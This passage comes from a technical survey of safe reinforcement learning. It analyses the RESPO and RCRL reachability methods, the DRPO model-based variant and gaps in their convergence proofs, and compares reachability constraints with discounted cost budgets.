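| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |

All the variation between states comes from $p$. In the algorithm, $\lambda$ has no state argument, and the list of settings confirms that it is a single learnable number. Only the RCRL and *Feasible Actor-Critic* baselines use a multiplier network. RESPO instead uses the REF to separate states that can be kept safe from those that can't.

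In the earlier one-decision problem, a single multiplier now produces the actions for which RCRL needed a different multiplier in each state. The reward value was $4a - a^2$, and the violation loss is now $\max\{a-b, 0\}$. With $\lambda = 2$, the policy takes $a = 2$ at $b = 3$, because the loss is zero for any action up to 3, and $a = 1$ at $b = 1$, where the weighted slope of the loss offsets the slope of the reward. At $b = -1$ no action is safe, so $p = 1$, the reward drops out and the policy minimizes the loss by taking $a = 0$.

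The single $\lambda$ still has to be high enough for the most demanding feasible state. At $b = 0.25$ that takes 3.5, which then applies at $b = 1$ and $b = 3$ too, but does no harm there. In larger problems the requirement can be severe. Ganai and colleagues derive a value of $\lambda$ beyond which reducing cost always takes priority over reward:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T} H_\Delta P_{\min}},$$

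where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $T$ is now the length of an episode, $H_\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two losses and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the sample. With $R_{\max} = H_\Delta = 1$, a discount of 0.99, episodes of 1,000 steps and $P_{\min} = 0.01$, it comes to about 230 million. This is a sufficient value and far less may do, but it gives no practical guide to setting a cap.

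RESPO's weight on cost always lies between 1 and $\lambda$, so an infeasible state can't dominate the loss as it can in RCRL when that state's own multiplier rises to a cap.

### One round of training

RESPO collects trajectories with the current policy and makes five updates. The reward critic $Q$ moves towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and the cost critic $Q_c$ towards $h(s) + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$. The policy then makes actions less likely in proportion to

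$$-(1-p(s))\,Q(s,a) + \big[\lambda(1-p(s)) + p(s)\big]\,Q_c(s,a).$$

The REF moves towards its discounted target. Finally, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to $(1-p(s))\,Q_c(s,a)$. (The printed algorithm has a minus sign in this update, which would lower the multiplier whenever there is a cost, but the proof has a plus sign.) The factor $1-p$ keeps states that cannot be made safe from driving up the multiplier for all the others. Since costs are never negative, accurate critics never lower $\lambda$.

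The starting learning rates are $10^{-3}$ for the critics, $3\times10^{-4}$ for the policy, $10^{-4}$ for the REF and $5\times10^{-5}$ for the multiplier. All decay linearly to zero, so their ratio stays at 20:6:2:1. This spread is much narrower than in RCRL's off-policy version.

The REF $p$ is trained on data from the current policy, so it estimates that policy's probability of a violation, while the objective requires the safest policy's. Ganai and colleagues argue that errors in $p$ correct themselves. If $p$ is wrongly close to 1 at a feasible state, the policy there minimizes cost alone and becomes safe, so $p$ falls. If $p$ is wrongly close to 0 at an infeasible state, the violations that follow raise it. The policy therefore has to adapt faster than the REF, or the method treats states as infeasible just because the current policy is unsafe there. The multiplier has to adapt more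 slowly than the REF, since it would otherwise grow before $p$ had separated feasible from infeasible states. The convergence theorem depends on this ordering, and in their ablations a faster or slower REF lowered the reward.

The objective weights a whole trajectory by $p$ at its starting state, while the policy update uses $p$ at each state visited. Suppose the double integrator starts at position 2 and speed 2, overshoots the limit and comes back. The objective gives no weight to any reward from that start, including what the point could earn after its return. In the update, reward counts again as soon as $p$ has fallen. This behavior is more useful, but the update isn't the gradient of the stated objective.

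### Getting back into the feasible set

The second proposition addresses the criticism about recovery. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and some policy can lead from $s$ into its own feasible set in finitely many steps. Then, for every discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy of the deterministic RESPO problem also reaches its own feasible set in finitely many steps, and does so at the lowest possible discounted cost.

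The proof compares the cost of returning with the cost of never returning. If a return takes $m-1$ steps and no loss exceeds $H_{\max}$, returning costs at most

$$H_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{m-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A trajectory that never returns must keep violating the constraint, since otherwise it would have entered the feasible set. If at most $w$ steps separate one violation from the next, and every violation costs at least $H_{\min}$, then staying out costs at least

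$$H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^w}{1-\gamma^w}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first bound approaches $(m-1)H_{\max}$ and the second grows without limit, so returning eventually becomes cheaper.

The robot in the hazard shows why the discount matters. Leaving gives a discounted loss of $3 + 3\gamma$ and staying gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, so leaving has the smaller loss only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. This condition is easy to meet, but the threshold is higher when violations are rare. Suppose returning means a loss of 1 on each of the next ten steps, while staying out means a loss of 1 on every hundredth step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Ganai and colleagues use in their experiments, the discounted loss is about 9.5 for returning and 0.58 for staying out, so the optimal policy stays out and violates the constraint forever. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the losses are 9.9 and 9.5, and returning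 has the smaller loss only when $\gamma$ is slightly higher still.

The proof assumes that $w$ is finite. This is true in a finite deterministic problem, because a fixed policy ends up in a cycle, and a cycle outside the feasible set must contain a violation. In an infinite state space, the gaps between violations can grow without limit. If the controller could postpone its next violation for as long as it liked, then for any discount factor below 1, some delay would make staying outside the feasible set preferable to entering it. The proposition also doesn't cover random dynamics, which are the reason for introducing the REF.

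### When no state is perfectly safe

RESPO defines the feasible set of a policy as the states where $\phi^\pi(s) = 0$. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, is a hard test for this definition, because a large enough gust can push a drone out of its corridor from anywhere. Suppose that every step carries a chance $\varepsilon$ of violation, whatever the policy does. Over an unlimited horizon a violation is then certain, so $\phi = 1$ at every state and the feasible set is empty for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. The discounted version solves $p = \gamma\,(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,p)$, which gives

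$$p = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Chance of violation per step | Probability over all time | Probability within 1,000 steps | $p$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ganai and colleagues introduce the discount to ensure convergence. Under persistent noise, the discount also makes the REF informative, because the discounted estimate can distinguish a nearly safe system from a highly unsafe one, whereas the true probability of violation over all time can't.

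The multiplier has no such protection. The cost value is now positive at every state and $p$ is below 1, so every update raises $\lambda$ until it reaches its cap. With a high enough cap, the formal solution is the safest policy, and reward has almost no effect on it. How much reward the policy earns in practice depends on the cap and on how large $\lambda$ has grown when training stops. The problem applies to one of RESPO's own test environments, in which a drone flies in a circle, because its transitions have Gaussian noise.

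The natural fix is to tolerate a small probability of violation. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025), for instance, defines a system as safe within $N$ steps with probability $1-\rho$ if its chance of reaching the unsafe set in that time is at most $\rho$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the first row of the table passes and the other two fail. But this definition requires choosing $\rho$ and $N$, and one advantage of a hard constraint was that it needed no such threshold.

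### Ranking several constraints

A separate REF for each hard constraint allows RESPO to rank them. In Ganai and colleagues' example, two drones have to pass through a narrow tunnel. The first hard constraint is that neither hits a wall. The second is that they stay more than 0.5 metres apart. A soft constraint, which the drones may break when necessary, asks them to stay within 0.8 metres so that they can communicate. Write $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the cost values of the hard constraints, $V_{\text{soft}}$ for that of the soft one and $\chi$ for its budget. The quantity to minimize over policies and maximize over multipliers is the expectation of

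$$\Big[\big(-V + \lambda_{\text{soft}}(V_{\text{soft}}-\chi) + \lambda_2 V_2\big)(1-p_2) + p_2 V_2 + \lambda_1 V_1\Big](1-p_1) + p_1 V_1.$$

When $p_1 = 1$, the objective depends only on contact with the walls. When $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2 = 1$, the policy minimizes $V_2 + \lambda_1 V_1$, so it reduces violations of the distance constraint while still being penalized for contact with a wall. Reward and communication enter the objective only when both probabilities are below 1.

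Suppose the drones can satisfy either hard constraint but not both. With ideal REFs, each computed for its own constraint alone, $p_1$ and $p_2$ would both be 0 and the formula wouldn't rank the two constraints. The ranking arises because the learned REFs depend on the current policy. If that policy hits a wall to keep its distance, $p_1$ rises to 1 and only the wall term remains in the loss, which drives the policy away from the wall. If it breaks the distance constraint to avoid the wall, $p_2$ rises to 1, but the wall term stays in the loss, and a large enough $\lambda_1$ keeps the policy away from the wall. In the simulated tunnel, RESPO's drones avoid the walls and temporarily break the distance constraint.

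### Uncertainty about the model

A prediction of safety may be wrong because the world is random or, when a method learns a model of the dynamics, because that model is uncertain. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) extend RCRL to learned models to reduce violations during training, a problem that RCRL and RESPO both leave unsolved.

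The method, called DRPO, trains several models of the dynamics on different batches of data and generates most of its training experience from them. Different models predict different trajectories, so the safety value of an action becomes a random variable. DRPO learns its distribution, the distributional reachability certificate, and constrains a high quantile. If the $\beta$-quantile is at most 0, the action is safe with probability at least $\beta$, provided the distribution is right. For simplicity the distribution is Gaussian, with a network for its mean $\mu$ and another for its standard deviation $\sigma$, and the constraint becomes

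$$\mu(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a) \le 0,$$

where $k = 1$, 2 or 3 corresponds to $\beta = 0.841$, 0.977 or 0.999.

The Gaussian shape is convenient but fits rare accidents badly. Suppose the safety value is −0.5 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. The mean is −0.485 and the standard deviation is about 0.149, so even with $k = 3$ the mean plus $k$ standard deviations is about −0.04, which is below zero. The action therefore passes as 99.9 percent safe when it is only 99 percent safe. If the chance of violation is 10 percent instead, the mean is −0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the action fails at $k = 1$ although it is 90 percent safe and only 84.1 percent is required. Yu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian may be too coarse.

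DRPO also trains a second policy, the shield, which only minimizes the quantile. The constraint on the main policy uses the shield's certificate, so an action is acceptable if the shield could still keep the system safe afterwards. This permits more actions than requiring the main policy's own future behavior to be safe. During training, the shield's action replaces any action that fails the test. During evaluation, DRPO tries blends of the two actions in steps of a tenth. The stated purpose is to stay as close as possible to the main policy's choice, which requires the largest share of the main action that passes. The printed rule instead selects the smallest share that passes, which is zero whenever the shield's own action passes.

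On four tasks with five random seeds each, DRPO had the fewest training violations of all the methods tested. The baselines included RCRL's off-policy algorithm and two other model-based methods. Model-based methods generally had fewer violations because they need less real experience, so DRPO's advantage over RCRL doesn't come from the certificate alone.

More data improves the model, which reduces the uncertainty behind DRPO's quantile and loosens its constraint, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in the environment behind RESPO's probability. DRPO also keeps RCRL's multiplier network. Outside the feasible set, it keeps RCRL's objective too, minimizing a quantile of the worst violation, so the criticism about recovery also applies to DRPO.

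### Feasible sets after RESPO

Several 2026 papers still use the deterministic setting that RESPO was designed to move beyond. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines feasible sets for a deterministic decision process. *FAITH* (2026) assumes unknown but deterministic dynamics and, like RCRL, minimizes the peak violation outside the feasible set.

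*Safe Score Matching* (2026) allows random policies without estimating a probability of violation. At a feasible state, the policy may choose at random among actions whose optimal safety value is at most 0. If the dynamics are deterministic, every such action leads to another feasible state, so the system stays safe. If transitions are random, this argument holds only when every possible next state is feasible. A Gaussian policy doesn't meet the restriction on actions, because it gives some probability to every action. The learned version meets the restriction only approximately, and outside the feasible set it too minimizes the worst future violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also starts from deterministic policies and then applies the same optimal safety values to random ones.

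*From Global to Local* (2026) introduces probability later. It first learns a deterministic policy and a value function for reaching a goal safely, then uses sampling for a probabilistic check of the set of starting states that the value function marks as successful. The REF gives the probability that a trajectory from a given state violates the constraints, whereas this check assesses how far the learned set can be trusted.

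## What the convergence theorems prove

Yu et al. and Ganai et al. each prove that their training loop converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for their own problem. Yu et al.'s abstract adds that the largest feasible set "can be guaranteed" at that local optimum. This combines three claims: training converges to a local optimum, the policy found there meets the constraint from every feasible starting state, and its feasible set is the largest one. If the starting states cover the largest feasible set, the third claim follows from the second by the proposition proved earlier. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the proof of the first has gaps.

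### Learning with shrinking steps

Both proofs use stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that take small steps in noisy directions. The simplest case is estimating an average $m$ from noisy observations $y_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \beta_k\,(y_k - x_k).$$

The estimate converges to $m$ if the step sizes satisfy

$$\sum_k \beta_k = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \beta_k^2 < \infty.$$

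The first condition ensures that the steps are large enough in total for the estimate to reach $m$ from any starting point. With $\beta_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, whose sum is finite, half of the initial error would remain forever, even without noise. The second condition makes the noise in the estimate shrink to zero. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate would keep fluctuating around $m$, with a standard deviation of about 23 percent of a single observation's. Steps of $1/(k+1)$ meet both conditions.

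As the steps shrink, the noise averages out over many steps, and the estimate's path approaches the solution of a differential equation, here $\dot x = m - x$. One can then prove convergence by studying this equation instead of the noisy algorithm.

When several components learn at once, each gets its own step sizes, and the ratio of the slower steps to the faster ones must shrink to zero. The slower component then hardly moves while the faster one settles, and the faster one keeps up as the slower one changes. The analysis can therefore take the components one at a time. Both papers take this theory from a textbook by Vivek Borkar and its application to constrained learning from 2017 work by Yinlam Chow and colleagues.

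Step sizes of the form $k^{-c}$ meet the two conditions only if $c$ is above ½ and at most 1, so the exponents for all the time scales have to fit in that range. With exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the critics, the policy and the multiplier, each component is only 16 times slower than the next faster one after a million updates. RESPO needs four time scales, and with exponents of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 1, the factor drops to 8.

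### The critics, with the policy held fixed

On the fastest time scale, the policy and the multipliers count as fixed, so the critics only have to evaluate one policy. Yu and colleagues show that the critics' targets are contractions and conclude that the networks converge to the policy's true values. (For the safety critic, the limit is really the discounted value, which can make an infeasible state look feasible.)

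For a table with one entry per state and action, the contraction is enough. Gradient steps on the weights of a network are a different matter, as an adaptation of a textbook example shows. Suppose that state $A$ leads to state $B$, that $B$ leads back to itself, and that $h = 0$ in both, so both have a safety value of 0. The critic has a single weight $w$ and estimates $w$ at $A$ and $2w$ at $B$. It can represent the correct values exactly, with $w = 0$. Training samples the two transitions equally often, as it would if every episode started in $A$ and a time limit cut it off after two steps. For positive $w$, the target is $2\gamma w$ in both states, and the average update is

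$$w \leftarrow w + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(6\gamma - 5)\,w.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $6\gamma - 5$ is 0.94, so $w$ grows without limit. This critic meets every condition the RCRL theorem places on critics.

Ganai and colleagues also assume that their networks are expressive enough "to ensure convergence to global mininum" [sic]. Expressiveness alone doesn't ensure this, since the critic in the example can represent the right answer and still diverges, so they are in effect assuming the result of this step.

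### The policy and the multipliers

On the second time scale, the critics are accurate and the multipliers still count as fixed. Yu and colleagues split each policy update into a step down the gradient of the Lagrangian, sampling noise that averages to zero, and an error from the critics that vanishes as they converge. The policy weights then follow

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta, \xi),$$

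apart from a projection that keeps them in a bounded set. The Lagrangian never rises along such a path. Its excess over the value at a local minimum $\theta^*$ therefore serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the destination, non-negative around it and never increasing along the way. A path that starts close enough to $\theta^*$ ends there. The proof assumes this closeness and gives no reason why training should begin near a good minimum.

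The proof also assumes that the update is a gradient step on the Lagrangian. This fails in the earlier example, where state $C$ always leads to state $D$ and only $D$ offers a choice, if every episode starts in $C$. The surrogate Lagrangian then contains $\lambda(C)$ but not $\lambda(D)$, while the policy update at $D$ uses only $\lambda(D)$. The updates therefore aren't guaranteed to lower the function that the proof relies on, so the Lyapunov argument doesn't cover them.

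On the slowest time scale, the policy has reached the local minimum $\theta^*(\xi)$ for the current multiplier weights, and those weights climb:

$$\dot\xi = \nabla_\xi \mathcal L(\theta, \xi)\big|_{\theta = \theta^*(\xi)}.$$

This step requires the gradient to change smoothly with $\xi$. Yu and colleagues assert that it does, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. It fails in the one-decision problem with $b = 1$ if the reward value is $2a$ instead of $4a - a^2$. The best action is then 2 for any multiplier below 2 and 0 for any multiplier above it, so the safety value jumps from 1 to −1 as the multiplier rises past 2. The multiplier settles near 2, but the action keeps swinging between 0 and 2 instead of settling at 1, the best safe action. Slowing the multiplier down further narrows its swings but not the action's.

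The last step combines the two limits into a local saddle point,

$$\mathcal L(\theta^*, \xi) \le \mathcal L(\theta^*, \xi^*) \le \mathcal L(\theta, \xi^*),$$

from which a standard theorem yields local optimality. The right-hand inequality comes from the second time scale. The left-hand one compares different multipliers with the policy held at $\theta^*$, whereas the third time scale compares them with the policy readjusted to each. Readjusting the policy can only lower the Lagrangian, so an upper bound on the readjusted value gives no upper bound on the other. With a single multiplier this makes no difference, because the Lagrangian is linear in it. The output of a network isn't linear in the weights, so there the inequality needs a separate proof.

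### The assumptions and the experiments

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues discuss how their experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Finite sets of states and actions | Both sets are continuous |
| A bound on the length of every episode | Time limits of 360 and 1,000 steps |
| Some policy in the class meets every constraint | Nobody can check this before training |
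| Smooth networks with bounded rates of change | Bounds for neural networks are an open problem |
| Infinite sum of step sizes, widening gaps between time scales | A finite run with narrowing gaps in the drone task |

The RCRL paper says that the state and action spaces could be discretized with some loss of accuracy, but it keeps them continuous. Discretizing the actions would also conflict with the theorem's smoothness assumption. RCRL's policy outputs a single action for each state, and the theorem requires that action to vary smoothly with the weights. A smooth function can't jump between separate values, so with finitely many actions, changing the weights could never change the action. Taken literally, the assumptions would then allow only one policy. RESPO avoids this conflict because its policy outputs probabilities, which can vary smoothly even when the number of actions is finite.

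Limiting episodes to $T$ steps weakens the goal from persistent safety to safety until the episode ends. A drone drifting slowly towards the edge of its corridor therefore counts as safe if the episode ends before it gets there.

A finite training run can't violate the step-size conditions, because any finite sequence of learning rates can be extended to an infinite one that satisfies them. For the same reason, the theorem implies nothing about where a finite run stops. Neither paper gives a rate of convergence.

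The theorem also concerns a deterministic policy, whereas a random one collects RCRL's training data.

The third assumption in the table is called "strict feasibility", which normally means that some policy satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. Yu and colleagues require only a safety value of at most 0. In convex problems, strict inequality is the usual guarantee that finite multipliers exist, and without it they may not. For example, let $b = 0$ in the earlier variant, where the safety value is $a^2 - b$. The action $a = 0$ meets the constraint exactly, so the assumption holds, but the policy takes $a = 2/(1+\lambda)$ and violates the constraint at every finite $\lambda$.

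Requiring a policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin would conflict with the aim of recovering the largest feasible set. On the double integrator, the state with position 1 and speed 2 has an optimal safety value of exactly 0, so no policy has a margin there. Starting states that cover the whole feasible set include such boundary states. RESPO's version of the assumption has the same name and requires a cost value of at most 0. Costs are never negative, so the value must be exactly 0, and a strict inequality could never hold.

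### A saddle point that violates a constraint

Even if training reaches a saddle point, the policy there is guaranteed to meet every constraint only if the multipliers can vary freely from state to state, and a network restricts how they vary. The theorem requires the multiplier network to be smooth in its weights, but this doesn't rule out a network that outputs the same multiplier for every state.

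The multiplier update averages the product of each state's safety value and the gradient of its multiplier. If the network outputs the same multiplier for every state, that gradient is also the same for every state, so the update is proportional to the mean safety value. For two equally sampled states with safety values of +1 and −1, the update is zero, and the multiplier stops changing even though one of the states still violates the constraint.

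The policy can be at its optimum too. In the one-decision problem with two equally likely states, $b = 0$ and $b = 2$, and one shared multiplier, the policy takes $a = 1$ in both states at $\lambda = 2$, which gives exactly these safety values. No other pair of actions lowers the Lagrangian. Changing the multiplier doesn't raise it, because the two safety terms cancel, so this is a global saddle point. Training moves directly toward it because the mean safety value is $1 - \lambda/2$, which makes the multiplier rise when it is below 2 and fall when it is above.

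The correct solution takes $a = 0$ in the first state and $a = 2$ in the second, for an average reward of 2. The policy at the saddle point earns 3 by violating the first constraint. The assumptions about smoothness, step sizes and the existence of a safe policy all hold, yet the limit isn't a local optimum of the constrained problem because it violates a constraint. The theorem needs the further assumption that the multiplier network can raise one state's multiplier without raising the others.

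A table of multipliers can set each state's multiplier separately, while a constant applies the same multiplier to every state. A network lies somewhere between the two. RCRL's network for the drone task has roughly 69,000 weights, so a zero gradient imposes roughly 69,000 conditions on the states' safety values. If the states outnumber the weights, some patterns of violations and margins cancel exactly in the gradient. Cancellation is most plausible between neighbouring states, where the network's gradients are similar and a comfortable margin at one state can offset a small violation at another.

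The violation loss removes this problem. In the same example, the losses at $a = 1$ are 1 and 0. No negative value offsets the violation, so even a single multiplier keeps rising towards 4, where the policy takes the correct actions.

Zhang and colleagues later proved convergence for multiplier networks by adding the missing assumption that the network fits every state's target exactly. In the limit, every state then satisfies its constraint, and its multiplier is zero wherever the constraint is slack. The proof shows that the distance from the current multipliers to any optimal set of multipliers never grows. Without an exact fit, the quadratic penalty in their method can still reduce constraint violations. If the network in the two-state example could output only a constant, a penalty factor of 5 would lower the action at $b = 0$ from 1 to about 0.29. A larger factor would shrink the violation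 further but never eliminate it.

Free multipliers aren't sufficient either, because the policy may get stuck. Suppose a drone has to fly through a wall with two openings. The left one is too narrow by 0.2, and the right one is wide enough. If the policy aims at the middle of the left opening, any small change of course makes the collision worse, so the multiplier climbs to its cap and then neither it nor the policy changes. This is a local saddle point of the capped Lagrangian, and the drone hits the wall from a state where it could have flown through safely. The multiplier has the same value as it would in a state where no policy could avoid a collision. Assuming that a safe policy exists doesn't help, because the gradient doesn't lead to it.

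### Where RESPO inserts the reachability estimate

RESPO's proof follows the same plan but adds a time scale for the REF, which updates more slowly than the policy and faster than the multiplier. When analyzing the REF's updates, the proof therefore treats the policy as already converged for the current REF, and $\lambda$ as fixed.

Ganai and colleagues show that the REF's target is a contraction for a fixed policy and conclude that the learned REF $p$ converges to that of the settled policy. But on this time scale the policy readjusts whenever $p$ changes. Suppose that in some state a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one earns 10 and leads to a violation with a loss of 1. Ignore discounting and let $\lambda = 5$. The weight on the loss relative to reward is $\lambda + p/(1-p)$, which reaches 10 at $p = 5/6$. Below that point the policy takes the risky action and $p$ rises towards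 1, while above it the policy takes the safe action and $p$ falls towards 0. So the policy keeps switching and $p$ hovers around 5/6, although the violation probability is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. Meanwhile, the violations push $\lambda$ up, and the switching ends once $\lambda$ passes 10.

The next part of the proof is meant to show that $p$ approaches the REF of a safest policy. Ganai and colleagues divide the policy's loss by $1-p$, which gives

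$$-Q + Q_c\Big[\lambda + \frac{p}{1-p}\Big] \quad \text{if } p < 1, \qquad Q_c \quad \text{if } p = 1.$$

The paper gives the two conditions as $p > 0$ and $p = 0$, in both the preprint and the published version. These can't be right, because the first formula would divide by zero at $p = 1$ and the second would ignore reward exactly where there is no risk. The error doesn't affect the argument, which only needs the coefficient on cost to be at least $\lambda$. The division is a more serious problem because it uses a different number at each state, which changes the states' relative weights. This is harmless only if the policy can choose its action in each state separately.

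Since cost is weighted by at least $\lambda$, Ganai and colleagues conclude that the settled policy is at least as safe as a local optimum of $-Q + \lambda Q_c$. As $\lambda$ grows, cost outweighs reward, and such a policy approaches one that minimizes cost alone. The learned REF therefore approaches the safest policy's REF only as the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ grows without limit. With a cap of 5 in the example, $\lambda$ could never pass 10, and $p$ would keep hovering around 5/6, although the safest policy has an REF of 0. "Safest" also means only locally safest, since the policy may be stuck at a poor local minimum of cost, like the drone at the narrow opening.

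Even an unlimited cap is enough only because the theorem assumes a finite problem, where the smallest non-zero loss $H_{\min}$ is above zero. Any violation within $T$ steps adds at least $\gamma^T H_{\min}$ to the discounted cost of its trajectory, so

$$\phi^\pi(s) \le \frac{V_c^\pi(s)}{\gamma^T H_{\min}},$$

and the probability of a violation goes to zero with the cost. In a continuous problem, losses can be arbitrarily small. Suppose that action $a$ leads to a state with a loss of $a^2$ and has a reward value of $4a - a^2$. The policy chooses a smaller action as $\lambda$ grows, but never exactly zero. The cost vanishes in the limit, while every one of these policies violates the constraint with certainty. The learned REF stays at $\gamma$, one step from a violation, although $a = 0$ is completely safe. A 0/1 cost would prevent this, since its smallest non-zero value is 1.

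For the final step, Ganai and colleagues present the policy, the REF and the multiplier together as a saddle point. This treats REF training as minimizing the Lagrangian, but the REF is trained toward a separate target. At an infeasible state with a return of 5, a cost value of 1 and $\lambda = 2$, the Lagrangian is 1 at the correct REF value, $p = 1$, and −3 at $p = 0$, so minimizing it would move the REF away from the correct value. A saddle point is possible only between the policy and the multiplier, with the REF held at its limit.

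### How large the multiplier would have to be

Since an infinite cap is impossible, Ganai and colleagues derive the finite bound on $\lambda$ given earlier. It is the largest possible gain in return, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, divided by what they take to be the smallest possible reduction in cost, $\gamma^T H_\Delta P_{\min}$.

The earlier calculation used $\gamma = 0.99$, episodes of 1,000 steps and $P_{\min} = 0.01$, and gave a bound of about 230 million. Even with $P_{\min} = 1$, which makes the smallest reduction about $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, the bound is about 2.3 million, mostly because a violation at the last step is so heavily discounted. Shortening episodes to 100 steps would then lower the bound to about 270, while keeping 1,000 steps and raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would lower it to about 2,700.

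RESPO's multiplier starts with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. If a plain gradient step acts on $\lambda$ directly, with a cost value of 1 and $p = 0$, each update adds 0.00005. Reaching 2.3 million would then take 46 billion updates, and more as the rate decays. The trained policies' results were therefore obtained without a multiplier of this size.

The derivation also doesn't account for policies whose costs are nearly equal. If two policies each have a single violation with a loss of 1, one at step 999 and the other at step 1,000, their discounted costs differ by $\gamma^{999}(1-\gamma)$, about $4.4\times10^{-7}$, which is a hundredth of the supposed minimum. At $\lambda = 2.3$ million this difference is worth about 1 unit of return, so an extra return of 2 is enough to make the higher-cost policy preferable. For deterministic policies, the bound does make a violation-free policy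 preferable to any policy with a violation, but it doesn't guarantee the lowest cost when both policies violate the constraint.

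## Choosing between a reachability constraint and a cost budget

The convergence theorems take the constraint as given, but somebody has to choose it first. The main alternative to a reachability constraint is the cost budget of the constrained Markov decision process. The two requirements are

$$V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in \mathcal S_f\cap\mathcal S_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[V_c^\pi(s)] \le \eta.$$

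| | Reachability constraint | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Along a trajectory | Takes the largest $h$ | Adds up discounted costs |
| Across starting states | Applies to each feasible one | Averages over all of them |
| The designer chooses | $h$ and its scale, the critic's discount, the multiplier cap | The cost, its discount, the budget $\eta$ |
| Meeting it guarantees | No violation from any feasible start, under deterministic dynamics | An average discounted cost of at most $\eta$ |

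Yu and colleagues object that choosing the budget takes engineering intuition and that the right value changes from task to task. Ganai and colleagues add that people usually set it above zero, which permits some violations. A reachability constraint needs no such threshold, though a learned one still depends on the choice of $h$ and the discount. A budget does at least express the tolerated amount as a number, which people can debate.

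### What a budget of 0.05 permits

Suppose the cost is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ and budget $\eta = 0.05$. A single violation certain to happen at step 300 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so the budget permits it. It also permits a single violation with a probability of 5 percent at the first step, 14 percent at step 100 or 37 percent at step 200.

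A discounted cost budget also allows permanent violations if they start late enough. A policy that violates the constraint at every step from step $n$ onwards has a cost of $100\gamma^n$, which drops below 0.05 when $n = 757$. In the long run, this policy spends nearly all its time in violation. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out more generally in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average.

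The exact reachability constraint forbids all of this. A learned one is less strict, since a critic with the same discount and equal margins already accepts a violation 69 steps away. RCRL partly compensates by applying the constraint again at the states the policy visits, so the violation counts once it is close enough.

Averaging over starting states can hide a start that always fails. Suppose seven of eight equally likely starts lead to no violations, and the eighth always leads to one violation at step 100. The average cost is 0.046, within the budget. Training may even produce this pattern, because a policy earns the most reward under an average limit by allowing violations where they increase reward most. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) reports this on a double pendulum. Two standard budget methods learned to favor the task from some starting positions and safety from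 others, so they met the limit on average while costs varied widely between runs.

Removing the discount helps because, if the cost counts violations in an episode of fixed length, a budget of 0.05 implies at most a 5 percent chance of any violation. This follows because the expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same guarantee over 1,000 steps would require a budget of about two millionths. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, a policy with a 1 percent chance of violating the constraint for 100 steps, and no violations otherwise, has an expected count of 1, which is twenty times the budget, although 99 percent of its runs have no violations.

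### Why a budget of zero isn't enough

If every start is feasible, setting $\eta = 0$ fixes this problem. The average cost value can only be zero if every start has a cost value of zero, which is RESPO's condition for persistent safety, so averaging and discounting can no longer hide a violation.

But starting states usually include some infeasible ones. On the double integrator, with its 58 percent of infeasible safe states and at most 6.3 seconds until an unavoidable violation, the average discounted cost stays above 0.3 whatever the policy does, if episodes start uniformly in the safe set and the controller acts ten times per second. With a step size of 0.05, a single multiplier then gains at least 0.015 per update and passes 1,000 within 67,000 updates. It never comes down, because no cost is below the budget of zero. (A budget of 0.05 doesn't help here either. Any budget below the unavoidable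 cost sends the multiplier up forever, and nobody knows the unavoidable cost before training.)

A huge multiplier can distort the policy even at feasible states because it magnifies errors in the trained critics. With exact critics it would do no harm there, since the best safe action has zero cost. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, however, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two actions' costs outweighs any reward advantage below 10. The enormous gradients from infeasible starts also affect other states through the policy network's shared weights, so the policy gives up reward everywhere, even where there is no danger. Ganai and colleagues' zero-budget ablation, for instance, ended with a reward close to zero.

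Removing the infeasible starts requires knowing the feasible set, so RCRL and RESPO both learn to treat infeasible states differently during training.

### When the sum is what matters

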